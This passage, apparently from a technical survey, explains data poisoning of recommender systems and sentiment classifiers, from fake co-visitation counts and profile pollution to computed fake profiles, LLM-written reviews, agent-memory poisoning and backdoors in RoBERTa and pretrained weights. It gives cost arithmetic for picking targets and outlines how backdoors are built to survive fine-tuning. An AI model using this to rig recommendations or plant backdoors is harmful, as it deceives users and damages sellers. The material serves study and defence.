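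All these results come from adding invented profiles to stored data, so they show how the algorithms respond but not how often anyone attacks them. Lam and Riedl began their study partly because a long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were promoting new films with false ratings. They searched hard but found no sign of this. Twenty years later, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that attackers still use hand-built patterns. But fixed patterns are easier to detect once defenders know them, and Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, give this as a reason researchers moved on to attacks that compute each profile.

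### False visits and "also viewed" lists

An attacker has less to imitate when a service counts visits instead of ratings. To get a target into the "also viewed" list of a popular kettle, the attacker only has to make the same visitors appear to open both pages. If the last item on the list has 40 joint visits with the kettle and the target has 5, 36 false joint visits would bring the target to 41 and displace that item.

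An attack on a more popular page takes more false visits. If the kettle had ten times as many visitors and the other counts on its list grew in proportion, the item in last place would have 400 joint visits and the attacker would need 396 false ones. More people would also see the altered list. If the smaller page has 1,000 views a month and the larger one 10,000, each false visit yields about 28 views of the altered list on the smaller page and 25 on the larger.

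An attacker gets the most views per false visit from a busy page where the last item in the recommendation list has few joint visits. If that 10,000-view page had only 60 joint visits in last place, 56 false visits would be enough, or one for every 179 views. An operator can run the same calculation over its own pages to find the lists that need protection first.

In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) treat choosing which pages to attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker has a fixed number of false visits. In their simulation with 100,000 items, computing the best set of pages worked better than attacking the most popular pages first or picking pages at random. Hiding view counts reduces the threat but doesn't remove it, because an attacker who could see only the recommendation lists still achieved almost a third of the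 effect of one who knew all the counts.

Many services adjust the counts, since otherwise the most popular items would appear on every list. One common method divides the joint visits by the product of the two items' total visits. The total for the page attacked then cancels out of the comparison, and the target takes last place when

(target's joint visits + false visits) / (target's total visits + false visits) > last item's joint visits / last item's total visits

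Suppose the last item has 40 joint visits out of 400 in total, a ratio of 0.1, and the target has 5 out of 200. The target now needs only 17 false joint visits to pass it, because 22/217 is just over 0.1. A target with 5 joint visits out of 2,000 would need 217. The adjustment makes obscure items easier to promote. A service can counter this by excluding items below a minimum number of visits. With a minimum of 500, the target with 200 visits would need another 300 before it could appear.

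Demotion is harder, because an attacker can't delete genuine joint visits. The attacker can only remove an item from a recommendation list by lifting others above it. If a rival's toaster is third in a list of five, the items in fourth, fifth and sixth place must all overtake it.

### Experiments on real platforms

In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) tested profile pollution on YouTube, Google and Amazon. Profile pollution is a borderline case of data poisoning in which an attacker alters one genuine user's history. When the user opened a web page that the attacker controlled, the service recorded false views or searches as the user's own.

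On YouTube, the researchers picked 100 channels at random from the 2,000 with the most subscribers and tried to promote 25 videos from each. They tested the attack on new accounts by opening 114 videos. The promoted videos appeared beside all 114 and took both places that YouTube reserved for personal recommendations. New accounts are the easiest case, however, because they have no real views to offset the false ones.

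The attack worked less well on real accounts. The researchers recruited 22 volunteers with long viewing histories, and 14 of them (64%) saw a promoted video with each of the three videos they chose to watch. Among ten volunteers who shared their histories, longer histories tended to give more protection, but one account with almost 3,500 past views still showed a promoted video about 80% of the time.

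For Google, Xing and colleagues compared the short-term effect of recent searches with the longer-term effect of a user's whole search history.

| Starting position of the page | Measure of success | Recent searches | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| First page of results, below the top | Any rise in position | 371 of 846 (44%) | 851 of 4,959 (17%) |
| Second or third page | Reached the first page | 358 of 1,290 (28%) | 80 of 11,020 (under 1%) |

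Both columns probably overstate how well the attack works. For the short-term test, the researchers chose websites with distinctive keywords, which made promotion easier. For the long-term test, they tried 25 sets of search terms for each website and kept the best one. Many of the rises were also small. Among attacks that had already worked on new accounts, about 97% of the short-term ones and about 78% of the long-term ones worked again on ten volunteers' accounts.

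Amazon based most of the personal recommendations on its home page on products the customer had recently viewed, and one list on the latest search. Xing and colleagues altered both kinds of history and got Amazon to recommend reasonably popular products of their choice. Amazon kept the viewing history in the browser, so the customer didn't need to be logged in. The researchers didn't alter purchase histories because of possible side effects.

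Yang, Gong and Cai attacked recommendation lists that every visitor could see. They chose 20 items to promote and 20 to demote on each of YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They spent about a week estimating the counts they couldn't see, then three weeks sending false visits from one server, which they disguised with a commercial VPN that cost about $10 a month. On YouTube they sent roughly 2,400 false joint visits every 12 hours.

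By the end, each promoted video appeared on average in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos, which together had over 600,000 views. That total measures the past popularity of those other videos, not how many people saw the promoted ones. The researchers avoided very popular videos and mostly targeted ones with 500 to 10,000 views. More than half of their attempts on individual lists succeeded, and changes took 24 to 48 hours to appear.

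The attacks had smaller effects on the other services. A promoted restaurant on Yelp reached the lists of more than 20 others, and a promoted person on LinkedIn gained about 15 appearances. eBay gave much more weight to visits from registered users, so the researchers registered ten accounts by hand. Amazon showed "also viewed" lists only for slow-selling products and replaced them with purchase-based lists as sales grew. Yang, Gong and Cai dropped the products whose "also viewed" lists disappeared, so their Amazon results cover only products that kept them. They describe no comparison with untouched items on any of the five services, although recommendation lists also change without an attack.

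Ethical concerns limited both studies. Xing and colleagues used new accounts and volunteers, and tested only one channel on the volunteers to limit the inconvenience to them. Yang, Gong and Cai changed lists that real customers saw, arguing that no known method could have produced their results without affecting the live systems. They kept the attacks small and reported them to the companies, and their study was exempt from ethics board review. They discussed the risks to the services and their users but not to the owners of the demoted listings, who could have lost sales. Operators can avoid these risks by running the attack on a copy of their own data.

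These results are old, and neither they nor the platforms' later redesigns show whether any of these platforms is vulnerable today. In 2017 Yang, Gong and Cai said it was unclear whether their attack would work on the new deep-learning recommender that Google researchers had described for YouTube. Amazon's lists were changing even during the experiment. Google still learns from users' behaviour, as the 2025 court opinion on Navboost shows. But Navboost ranks results using clicks from users worldwide, whereas Xing and colleagues altered the results of one user at a time. The arithmetic of joint visits still applies to any service that builds its lists by counting them, including a small shop like Larkmarket.

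### Artificial streaming

Music services record plays as behaviour data. Artificial streaming means generating plays with software or paid listeners, either to collect royalties or to make a track look popular. The same false plays can do both, but proof that they earned royalties does not prove that they made the track look popular, or vice versa.

If a service divides $1 million a month among rights holders in proportion to plays, and has 100 million genuine plays that month, someone who adds 500,000 false ones collects almost $5,000. Spreading them over 10,000 tracks gives each track only 50 false plays, which may be too few to affect any list. The theft succeeds even if the service never recommends any of those tracks to a genuine listener.

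A second person who wants an audience instead might use 5,000 false plays, worth about $50, and have each account play a new track straight after songs by one well-known band. If the service counts which tracks the same accounts play, the new track may start to appear in recommendations for the band's fans. This second campaign involves a hundredth as much money as the first but could still affect recommendations far more.

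Bank transfers, account lists and play logs in court records can prove that someone obtained royalties by deception, but they don't show how the recommender used the plays. A streaming service's count of fraudulent streams doesn't show this either. It covers only the streams the service detected, and the service may have excluded them from payments but left them in the data its recommender learns from.

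To show that false plays altered recommendations, the service would have to produce the recommendation lists with and without those plays and compare the hit rate among genuine listeners. It would also need to check when it removed the plays. A service that settles royalties at the end of the month can withhold a payment in time, but by then its recommender may have been suggesting the track for weeks, and genuine listeners may have added plays.

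## Recommenders: computed attacks and attacks through text

A hand-built fake profile follows a fixed rule, such as giving top ratings to best-sellers. In a computed attack, a program searches for the ratings that would help the target item most, based on how the recommender is likely to learn from them. If the recommender also reads reviews, tags or descriptions, the attacker can choose words as well as ratings.

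### Poisoning as a two-level problem

In symbols, the attacker tries to solve

minimise A(θ*) by choosing F

where θ* = the θ that minimises L(G, θ) + L(F, θ)

G is the genuine data and F is the set of fake profiles. θ is the recommender's parameters, and L measures how badly they fit a dataset. θ* is the parameters the operator gets from ordinary training on both G and F. A is the attacker's loss, which falls as the target item rises in genuine users' recommendation lists. The attacker controls only F, and F affects A only through θ*. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the problem in essentially this form in *IndirectAD*.

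Finding the best fake profiles is hard for two reasons. Ratings are whole numbers, so the attacker can't improve a profile in tiny steps, and measuring the exact effect of any set of profiles requires retraining the recommender. A single profile that rates ten chosen films from 1 to 5 has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible versions. If training takes one minute, trying them all takes more than 18 years, and a real attacker would also have to choose the films and fill in many other profiles.

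### Ways to approximate the answer

One approach to choosing fake ratings uses gradients, which show how fast a result changes when an input changes slightly. Suppose a matrix factorisation model gives each user and each item one number and multiplies the two to predict a rating. If every user's number is 1, a common fitting method sets an item's number to the sum of its ratings divided by (number of ratings + 1). Two genuine ratings of 2 give 4/3, or about 1.33. A fake rating of 5 raises that to 9/4 = 2.25, and each point of the fake rating adds 1/4. The attacker can calculate this gradient without training anything. A program can therefore treat ratings as continuous, adjust them in the direction that helps the attack, and round them to values the site accepts.

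Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, computed attacks on two methods of fitting factorization models, while making the fake profiles mimic normal users. The attacker's loss can be defined to suit different aims. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), Li and colleagues considered an attacker who wants to make predictions wrong in general, and used adjustable weights to balance that aim against more targeted changes. They assumed a white-box setting to test the worst case.

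Influence functions use the model's current state to estimate the effect of adding or removing data, without retraining. In the toy model, an item with 99 genuine ratings of 2 has the number 198/100 = 1.98. The estimated effect of one fake 5 is (5 − 1.98)/100 = 0.0302, and the exact effect is 0.0299. With only two genuine ratings, the estimate is much less accurate, at 1.22 when the exact effect is 0.92. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, used the method to find the users with the most influence on a given target item. They describe their attack as the first poisoning attack on the top-N lists of matrix factorisation recommenders, and report that it outperformed existing attacks.

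Other recommenders treat the ratings as a graph that links users to items, and take random walks through it. Suppose a user has rated two films. The walk moves to one of them, then to someone who rated it, then to something that person rated. Suppose also that one of the two films has ten raters, including a fake profile that rated only that film and the target. The walk then reaches the target through that profile with probability 1/2 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 2.5%. The probability falls to 0.25% if the fake profile has twenty ratings, or if the film has 100 raters. The best filler items therefore depend on the graph's connections, which a fixed recipe does not take into account. Fang and colleagues computed profiles for graph-based recommenders in 2018. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists that attack as needing the full ratings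 table but not the model's design or parameters.

Deep-learning recommenders have no simple formula for θ*, so the attacker trains a surrogate model and uses it to compute the fake profiles. Huang and colleagues designed such an attack in 2021. Yang and colleagues later compared it with a gradient attack on matrix factorisation and two hand-built patterns. The table shows the hit rate at 10 for a target item among Amazon's musical instruments when the number of fake profiles equals 3% of the 1,429 users, or about 43 profiles with roughly seven ratings each.

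| Recommender | Random | Bandwagon | Gradient | Deep surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (matrix factorisation) | 26.5% | 29.7% | 39.0% | 43.8% |
| NCF (neural network) | 15.0% | 15.1% | 16.3% | 25.3% |
| LightGCN (neural network on a graph) | 6.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% | 15.1% |

The gradient attack clearly beat the hand-built patterns on matrix factorisation, for which it was designed, but gained little on the two neural networks. The attack computed for deep models did better on all three. On data from the review site Yelp, hit rates against LightGCN were much lower, at 1.2% for the bandwagon attack, 2.5% for the gradient attack and 6.0% for the deep surrogate. The comparison doesn't include hit rates from before the attacks, so it is better evidence of how the methods rank than of how much each one achieved.

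All these methods depend on how accurately the attacker simulates the operator's training. The toy model kept the users' numbers at 1, but real training also refits them, which changes the item numbers again. An attacker who ignores those later changes computes the wrong gradient. Tang, Wen and Wang found in 2020 that earlier methods had simulated this training inexactly, so a recommender that withstood one of them may have been facing a poorly computed attack.

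An attacker can also learn from the victim's responses by submitting some profiles, checking whether the target rises and building on whatever worked. Reinforcement learning automates this trial and error, and Song and colleagues used it against several recommenders, according to Mao and colleagues. A similar method for writing fake reviews needs regular feedback from the recommender, which Yang and colleagues consider impractical in most cases. At Larkmarket, which rebuilds its "also viewed" lists every night, 100 rounds would take more than three months.

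### Promoting an easier item first

Mao and colleagues say that earlier attacks typically needed fake profiles equal to at least 1% of a platform's users, or 10,000 accounts on a site with a million. Their attack, IndirectAD, aims to work with 0.05%, or 500 accounts.

It does so by promoting two items. Suppose a seller wants to show an obscure garlic press to people who mostly buy baking equipment. The fake profiles promote a cake tin, which is much easier to recommend to these buyers, and link it to the garlic press so that the recommender places the press closer to their tastes. Mao and colleagues call the easier item a trigger, but this isn't a backdoor, because nobody has to present the item later to activate the attack.

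The attacker first trains a surrogate on part of the data. For each candidate trigger, the program takes one step towards promoting it and records how much the attacker's loss falls. The item with the largest fall becomes the trigger. The program then puts the trigger and the target together in the fake profiles and adjusts the other entries to minimise

α × (loss for the target) + (1 − α) × (loss for the trigger)

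with α = 0.5. Testing all 20,679 books as triggers took about 3.4 hours. Testing only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and kept 95.5% of the hit rate.

The table shows the hit rate at 20 among the attacker's intended audience, with a poison rate of 0.1% and WRMF as the recommender. The older attack is by Tang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Fake profiles | No attack | Older attack | IndirectAD |
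|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
| Amazon arts and crafts | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Steam games | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens films | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |

With only five fake profiles, or 0.05%, IndirectAD still reached a hit rate of 0.38% on the books. All the corresponding percentages for books are whole multiples of 0.0952%, which would fit a group of 1,050 people. A hit rate of 1.14% would then be only twelve people, and 0.38% only four. On MovieLens at the 0.05% rate, the hit rate rose from 5.82% to 6.20%. That gain is smaller than the difference between the two MovieLens figures without any attack, 5.36% and 5.82%, so it may be noise.

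The gap between IndirectAD and the older attack also varied. In a separate test on the same books and recommender, with a randomly chosen audience, the older attack reached 0.31% and IndirectAD 0.74%. IndirectAD was still more than twice as effective, but the zeros in the main results make the gap look larger than it was in this test.

Unpopular books were harder to promote. With ten fake profiles and a random audience, the hit rate for books between the 75th and 95th percentiles of popularity rose from zero to 0.40%. It reached only 0.09% for books between the 50th and 75th percentiles, and 0.15% for the less popular half. IndirectAD still did better than the older attack in each group.

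The link between trigger and target can make the attack detectable. Mao and colleagues scored profiles by how often their items occur together across the data. The detector's AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random fake profile as more suspicious than a random genuine one, was 0.72 when every fake profile contained both trigger and target, and 0.61 when only 30% did. Guessing gives 0.5. But including both items in fewer fake profiles also cut the hit rate from 0.74% to 0.40%.

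Another published detector had an AUC of at most 0.22, which Mao and colleagues call extremely low. It usually ranked fake profiles as less suspicious than genuine ones. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of at least 0.78, so the detector did pick up a difference between the two. But an operator would have to discover this reversal on known examples before relying on it.

### Profiles with an age and an occupation

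Some recommenders use side features, such as a user's age, gender or occupation, as well as ratings. A fake profile with only ratings may not fit the input format of such a system. In *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, Wang and Du (2025) copy the side features of genuine users and train a generator to produce ratings to go with them. They train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish genuine combinations of side features and ratings from generated ones, and use its output to make the generator's profiles more plausible. The generator also learns from a surrogate which ratings promote the target.

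The attack added 50 fake users, each with at most 36 ratings, to 943 genuine MovieLens users. That is a poison rate of 5%, about 50 times the highest rate in the IndirectAD tests. None of the five target films appeared in any user's top five before the attack. The most successful target reached a hit rate at 5 of 57% with one version of the generator, compared with 30% for an older generator that also received side features.

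The attack's success depended heavily on how the recommender used the side features. In selected results from the same dataset, a neural recommender that mixed ratings and side features in a single path had a hit rate of 13%. A second version had a hit rate of 0.5%. It sent the side features to the final prediction by a separate route, which made it less dependent on the poisoned ratings. When Wang and Du removed the side features from their fake profiles and tested the profiles on recommenders that use only ratings, the attack failed. They conclude that the attack works only if the surrogate treats side features much as the victim does.

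Their claim that the profiles are hard to detect has the same weakness as the 0.22 result above. They treat a low detector AUC as a sign of stealth, and one detector's AUC was about 0.26 to 0.30 on the most successful target. Values so far below 0.5 suggest that the fake users were unusually typical, and a defender could in principle look for that.

### Reviews written to match the ratings

Some recommenders use the text of reviews to infer what users care about and what items are like. A review that praises a guitar tuner's display on a dark stage can link the tuner to people who play live, even if few of them have rated it. Yang and colleagues built RAGAN, which generates the ratings in a fake profile and a review for each rating.

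The attack program starts with genuine profiles of people who bought similar products and adapts their ratings. A language model then writes the reviews, using genuine reviews of similar items with the same rating as examples. The program varies the writing style so that the accounts don't all sound alike. It improves the profiles using scores from a surrogate model, which takes reviews as input and measures the effect on the target, and from a detector, which measures how suspicious the profiles look.

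The next table shows the hit rate at 10 for attacks on DeepCoNN, a recommender that uses review text. The attacker didn't know the model's parameters. The target's hit rate was zero on every dataset before the attack.

| Dataset | 0.5% fake profiles | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon musical instruments | 33.2% | 40.5% | 56.2% |
| Amazon car products | 17.8% | 21.9% | 46.2% |
| Yelp | 8.4% | 11.6% | 26.0% |

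For musical instruments, 0.5% is only about seven profiles. An earlier attack by the same group, using a weaker language model, reached 12.2% at that rate. These datasets are small, and the instruments dataset has only 900 items for ten places, so seven profiles would probably achieve much less in a large shop.

RAGAN also raised the hit rate against WRMF to 63.1% on musical instruments. WRMF does not use reviews, so the gain must come from the ratings. The reviews can still help indirectly, because they influence the feedback from the surrogate and the detector, and that feedback shapes the ratings. When Yang and colleagues withheld the example reviews from the language model, the hit rate against WRMF fell to 55.8%.

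Yang and colleagues present RAGAN as practical for an attacker with only part of the training data, but the 63.1% comes from a run with all of it. With half the data, the figure fell modestly to 57.8%. The evidence on detection is weaker, because they didn't test RAGAN against an independent detector that reads reviews. They show that the reviews read fluently and that the profiles lie among genuine ones on a plot produced with their own detector.

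### Altered tags and descriptions

A newer kind of recommender turns item texts and a summary of the user's tastes into embeddings, retrieves the items closest to that summary, and has a language model rank them. Editing an item's text can therefore change the recommendations directly.

In *Poison-RAG*, Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025) altered the tags of MovieLens films. They tried to promote long-tail films and demote popular ones. To make an unpopular film resemble popular ones, the attacker prefers tags that are common on popular films, rare on unpopular ones and close in meaning to the film itself. The score for each tag is

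log(share of the tag among popular films / share among unpopular films) × similarity to the film

If a tag accounts for 4% of the tags on popular films and 1% of those on unpopular ones, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 1.39. Multiplying it by a similarity of 0.8 gives a score of 1.11. To demote a popular film, the attacker swaps the two shares in the ratio.

About 70% of the items had no tags, so Nazary and colleagues also tested a version of the data in which a language model wrote a description of each film and a program extracted tags from the description. The table shows the results after the final reordering when the attacker altered one tag per film. Here a hit means the list contained a film the user was known to have chosen, so the figures measure accuracy within each group of films, not how widely the system recommended any one target.

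| Films | Original data, before and after | Generated descriptions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | 27.1%, then 25.5% | 35.9%, then 17.2% |
| Middling | 23.6%, then 25.8% | 27.0%, then 32.6% |
| Long tail | 7.6%, then 3.0% | 9.1%, then 3.0% |

The attack demoted popular films but also hurt the long-tail films it was supposed to help. Films of middling popularity, which the attacker hadn't tried to move, gained. The long-tail hit rate fell from 7.6% to 3.0%, but these percentages fit a group of only 66 test cases, so the fall may represent three lost hits. Nazary and colleagues suggest generated descriptions as a partial defence, mainly because of the improvement for films of middling popularity. But the hit rate for popular films fell by more than half with generated descriptions and only slightly without them.

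The results also depended on how the attacker chose tags. For the figures above, the attacker picked each film's tags from similar films. When the attacker instead used one pool of tags for the whole catalogue of original data, the hit rate for popular films *rose* to between 35.9% and 40.6%.

In a second study, *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*, Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite film descriptions instead. The model changed up to 10% of each description by adding emotional words, borrowing phrases from films of the opposite popularity, or both. In one test of the final list, combining both kinds of edit moved the promoted films up from an average rank of 7.0 to 4.7 in the version of the recommender based on OpenAI's models, but down from 5.3 to 7.5 in the version based on Sentence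 Transformer, an open embedding model.

Across all the study's promotion tests, the average rank improved in eight of nine comparisons with OpenAI's models but in only one of nine with Sentence Transformer. The edits meant to demote popular films moved them closer to the top in 16 of 18 comparisons, although the study claims that they demoted the films. In the other two comparisons, the films fell by 0.15 and 0.04 of a place. Average ranks also don't measure how many users saw the films.

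In one study, altered tags demoted popular films but failed to promote obscure ones. In the other, rewritten descriptions sometimes promoted obscure films but almost never demoted popular ones. An operator can't infer from either study how its own system will respond, but it can find out with little work by editing a few descriptions in a copy of the catalogue and rerunning the recommender. This test requires no fake accounts or retraining of the language model.

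### Agents that remember what they read

In an agent-based recommender, a language model simulates each user and each item. Each user agent has a written memory of the user's tastes, and each item agent has a description of the item. After a user agent and an item agent interact, the language model rewrites both texts. A false claim in an item's description can therefore spread to a user's memory and from there to the descriptions of other items.

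Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, tested this on AgentCF, an existing system, with 100 MovieLens users. They compromised a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the item agents, planted an obscure concept such as an esoteric film genre, and counted how many of the other agents adopted it. In the standard set-up, with 100 films, one attack spread the concept to 32% of the other user agents and 63% of the other item agents. Another attack, which planted the concept in films connected to many users, spread it to 65% and 74%.

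A detector that looked for compromised agents and stopped them from passing anything on reduced the first attack's reach to 6% of users but only to 47% of items. It did little to protect items when agents had fewer contacts. When each user dealt with one film at a time, for example, contamination among items was slightly higher with the detector (60%) than without it (57%).

Controlling a quarter of all agents is a generous assumption. In the main tests, Hu and colleagues also replaced some agents' basic instructions, which an outsider normally couldn't do without breaking into the system. Their tests of altered item descriptions are closer to what a dishonest seller could attempt. There, planting an idea worked much better than altering individual words, because the language model tended to correct odd wording when it rewrote a text but kept the idea. Poisoned items reached users directly,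 while poison in user profiles had to pass through an item to reach another user and spread less well.

Systems built on newer language models were harder to attack. Hu and colleagues think this is partly because those models have more world knowledge and are more likely to correct false claims when they update a memory. They relied mainly on another language model to judge the results, and they checked its judgments in places but didn't calibrate them against people's. They measured how far the planted concept spread, but did not test whether it moved a particular film up anyone's list. The spread still matters because an operator would have to remove every copy of the concept, as with the review claims that Larkmarket's assistant might store.

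## Sentiment analysis: corrupting the classifier

False ratings usually promote or demote a particular item. False training examples change how a sentiment classifier reads words, so it can misread texts by people who have nothing to do with the attack. An honest customer who complains about a leaking kettle may then appear in a report as a satisfied one. (Fake reviews can also distort a report while the classifier works correctly, simply because the report counts them.)

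### Free labels

A classifier needs many labeled examples, and paying people to label them is expensive, so an operator may use free star ratings as labels instead. For posts without stars, some operators collect those that contain a smiling or frowning emoticon, use the emoticon as the label, and delete it from the text so that the classifier has to learn from the words.

Using emoticons and star ratings as free sentiment labels is reasonable when people write sincerely. *Exploiting Emoticons in Sentiment Analysis*, which tested its method on 2,080 Dutch tweets and forum messages, concludes that an emoticon's sentiment dominates that of the words around it. But free labels let a stranger choose both the text and its label. Suppose an attacker wants the name of a fictional kettle brand, Ploverton, to count as praise. They can write a bland sentence about a Ploverton kettle and give it five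 stars. Paid staff would probably have labeled the same sentence neutral.

Kotinas and Fakotakis (2018) warn in *Text Analysis for Decision Making Under Adversarial Environments* that sentiment tools rely on public, editable collections for evaluation as well as training. If an operator trains on 90% of the collected posts and tests on the other 10%, the test set will contain false labels too. The test then counts the classifier as correct whenever it reproduces one of the attacker's false labels. The operator can avoid this by having its own staff choose and label a few hundred test texts.

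### How fifty reviews change one word

Naive Bayes, one of the simplest classifiers, shows the effect of free labels clearly. It counts how many positive and negative reviews contain each word, and combines the results as if words occurred independently of one another. For each word and class it calculates

(reviews in the class that contain the word + 1) / (reviews in the class + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 come from add-one smoothing. Without them, a word that had never appeared in a negative review would get a negative-class probability of zero, and so would any text containing it, regardless of its other words.

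Suppose the training data has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and "Ploverton" occurs in 10 of each. With add-one smoothing, the estimated probability that a review contains the name is 11/1,002 for both classes, so the name doesn't affect the classification. An attacker then adds 50 five-star reviews that mention Ploverton. The estimate for positive reviews rises to 61/1,052, or about 0.058, while the estimate for negative reviews stays at about 0.011. The name now favours "positive" by about 5.3 to 1.

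A genuine customer then writes that a Ploverton kettle leaks. Suppose "leaks" occurs in 20 positive and 80 negative reviews, and no other word in the complaint matters. Before the attack, the classifier favoured "negative" by 81 to 21, or almost 4 to 1. After it, the odds in favour of "positive" are

5.28 (the name) × 0.247 ("leaks") × 1.05 (the larger number of positive reviews) ≈ 1.37

and the complaint counts as praise. Thirty-three fake reviews would have been just enough.

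Fake reviews have less effect on how the classifier treats a well-known brand. If the brand's name had appeared in 100 reviews of each class, the same 50 fake reviews would make it favour "positive" by only 1.4 to 1. If the name had never appeared, the ratio would be about 49 to 1. New brands are therefore the most vulnerable, as are new items in recommender systems.

The attack is hard to detect from overall accuracy. Only 10 of the 2,000 genuine reviews are negative and mention Ploverton, so if the classifier misclassified all ten, its accuracy on the 2,000 would fall by half a percentage point. But a report on Ploverton would show 100% approval instead of 50%.

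### Limits on a practical attacker

Fifty copies of one review would not have this effect, because cleaning removes duplicates. The one remaining copy would make the name favour "positive" by only about 1.09 to 1. Newell and colleagues designed their attacks around such limits. Their attacker wants to lower the classifier's accuracy, but the false texts must still do damage after the victim has cleaned them, labeled them and extracted features. Cleaning may change the text, and the victim may not give it the label the attacker wanted.

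Feature extraction imposes another limit, which *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) credits to Newell and colleagues. A program computing the most damaging training example may assign the word "banana" a value of 0.37, but a real text either contains the word or doesn't. Newell and colleagues had to adapt existing attacks to work within the limits they faced.

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that adding 3% poisoned data, or about 750 examples, to 25,000 reviews from the film site IMDb raised a classifier's test error from 12% to 23%. The study represented each review by the words it contained and searched for harmful examples made of whole words. It assumed that the operator removes outliers before training, but this did little to constrain the attacker on the IMDb data. One likely reason is that the reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, which gives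 the attacker a lot of choice. However, the features ignore word order, so the computed examples might not make readable reviews, and a human moderator could notice them even if an outlier filter didn't.

An operator who tests the classifier on trustworthy examples can easily notice an attack that nearly doubles the error rate. Backdoors are harder to detect this way because they don't change how the classifier labels ordinary texts.

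### A backdoor that needs a trigger sentence

In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) planted a backdoor in a neural network that reads a review word by word. The attacker knows nothing about the network and has only a small part of the training data.

The attacker picks an innocuous trigger sentence, such as a remark about having seen a 3D film, inserts it at a random place in each of several negative reviews, and changes their labels to positive. The operator trains the classifier on these along with the ordinary reviews. Since the trigger is the one thing the altered reviews share, the classifier learns to associate it with "positive". Because its position varies, the classifier learns to respond to it anywhere in a review. When the attacker later adds the sentence to a new negative review, the classifier labels it positive.

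Dai and Chen trained on 10,000 IMDb reviews and tested each trigger on 300 negative ones. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over five runs.

| Poisoned reviews | Five-word trigger | Ten-word trigger | Fifteen-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 100 (1%) | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 200 (2%) | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| 500 (5%) | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

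Accuracy on clean reviews was 84.5% without poisoning and between 83.5% and 84.4% with it, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. A clean network would also misread perhaps 15% of the negative reviews, but that explains only a small part of the attack's success rates.

The backdoor is less obviously useful against a review site, because the attacker has to write the later reviews and could simply make them positive. It is more useful against a filter, when the attacker wants the software to pass a hostile text so that people see it. Dai and Chen's other example is spam that gets past a spam detector. They suggest that the poisoned data could enter through outsourced training or a malicious insider, but anyone who can post reviews can supply it if the operator uses star ratings as labels.

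### A film title as the trigger

A trigger is much more useful to an attacker if other people use it naturally. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) turned the title of a James Bond film into a trigger for positive sentiment. Once a firm has trained its model on the poisoned data, the attacker only has to wait for people to mention the film.

The simple version resembles the Ploverton attack. The attacker writes negative sentences that contain the title and labels them positive. With 50 such examples in the training data, the classifier labeled all 100 negative test sentences containing the title as positive. But anyone who noticed the strange results could search the training data for the title and delete the examples.

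Wallace and colleagues therefore made examples that don't mention the film at all. A program starts with the sentences that contain the title and replaces one piece of text at a time. For each possible replacement, it estimates how one training step on the altered example would change the model's predictions for other sentences about the film. It keeps replacements that push those predictions towards "positive", and continues until no part of the title remains. This is the two-level problem from computed attacks on recommenders, with one training step used to approximate all of training. The program averages its estimates over several models because the attacker doesn't know the victim's parameters.

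The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on 67,439 labeled film-review sentences and fragments. With fifty poisoned examples that omitted the title, about 0.07% of the training data, the attack succeeded 49% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%. The method also worked to varying degrees for the name of an academic conference and for the phrase "this talentless actor", which is harder to make the model classify as positive because it is an insult.

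It is unclear exactly why the concealed examples work. One reason may be that the model gives them embeddings close to those of sentences about the film. Wallace and colleagues found that this was true of some, but many were further from those sentences than ordinary training examples were. The attack requires some knowledge of the victim's data and model design, and the concealed examples often read badly. When *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) ran the same code on a review praising a "coming-of-age story", one result contained the non-word "comesowdergo-age".

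### Poisoned weights and word embeddings

A model that the operator downloads can also contain a backdoor. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, designed a backdoor to survive fine-tuning, in which the operator trains a pretrained model further on labeled examples.

During fine-tuning, each step changes the model's weights in the direction that reduces its errors on the operator's data. If the same step also weakens the backdoor, the backdoor gradually disappears. The attacker therefore prepares the weights by minimising

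poison loss + λ × max(0, −(poison gradient · fine-tuning gradient))

The poison loss measures how often the trigger fails. The formula adds a penalty, scaled by λ, only when the dot product of the two gradients is negative, which means that fine-tuning would weaken the backdoor. The attacker estimates the fine-tuning gradient from similar public data.

Kurita and colleagues also chose rare, meaningless strings as triggers. They gave each string the average embedding of ten strongly positive words before training the backdoor. These strings seldom appear in the operator's data, so fine-tuning hardly changes their embeddings.

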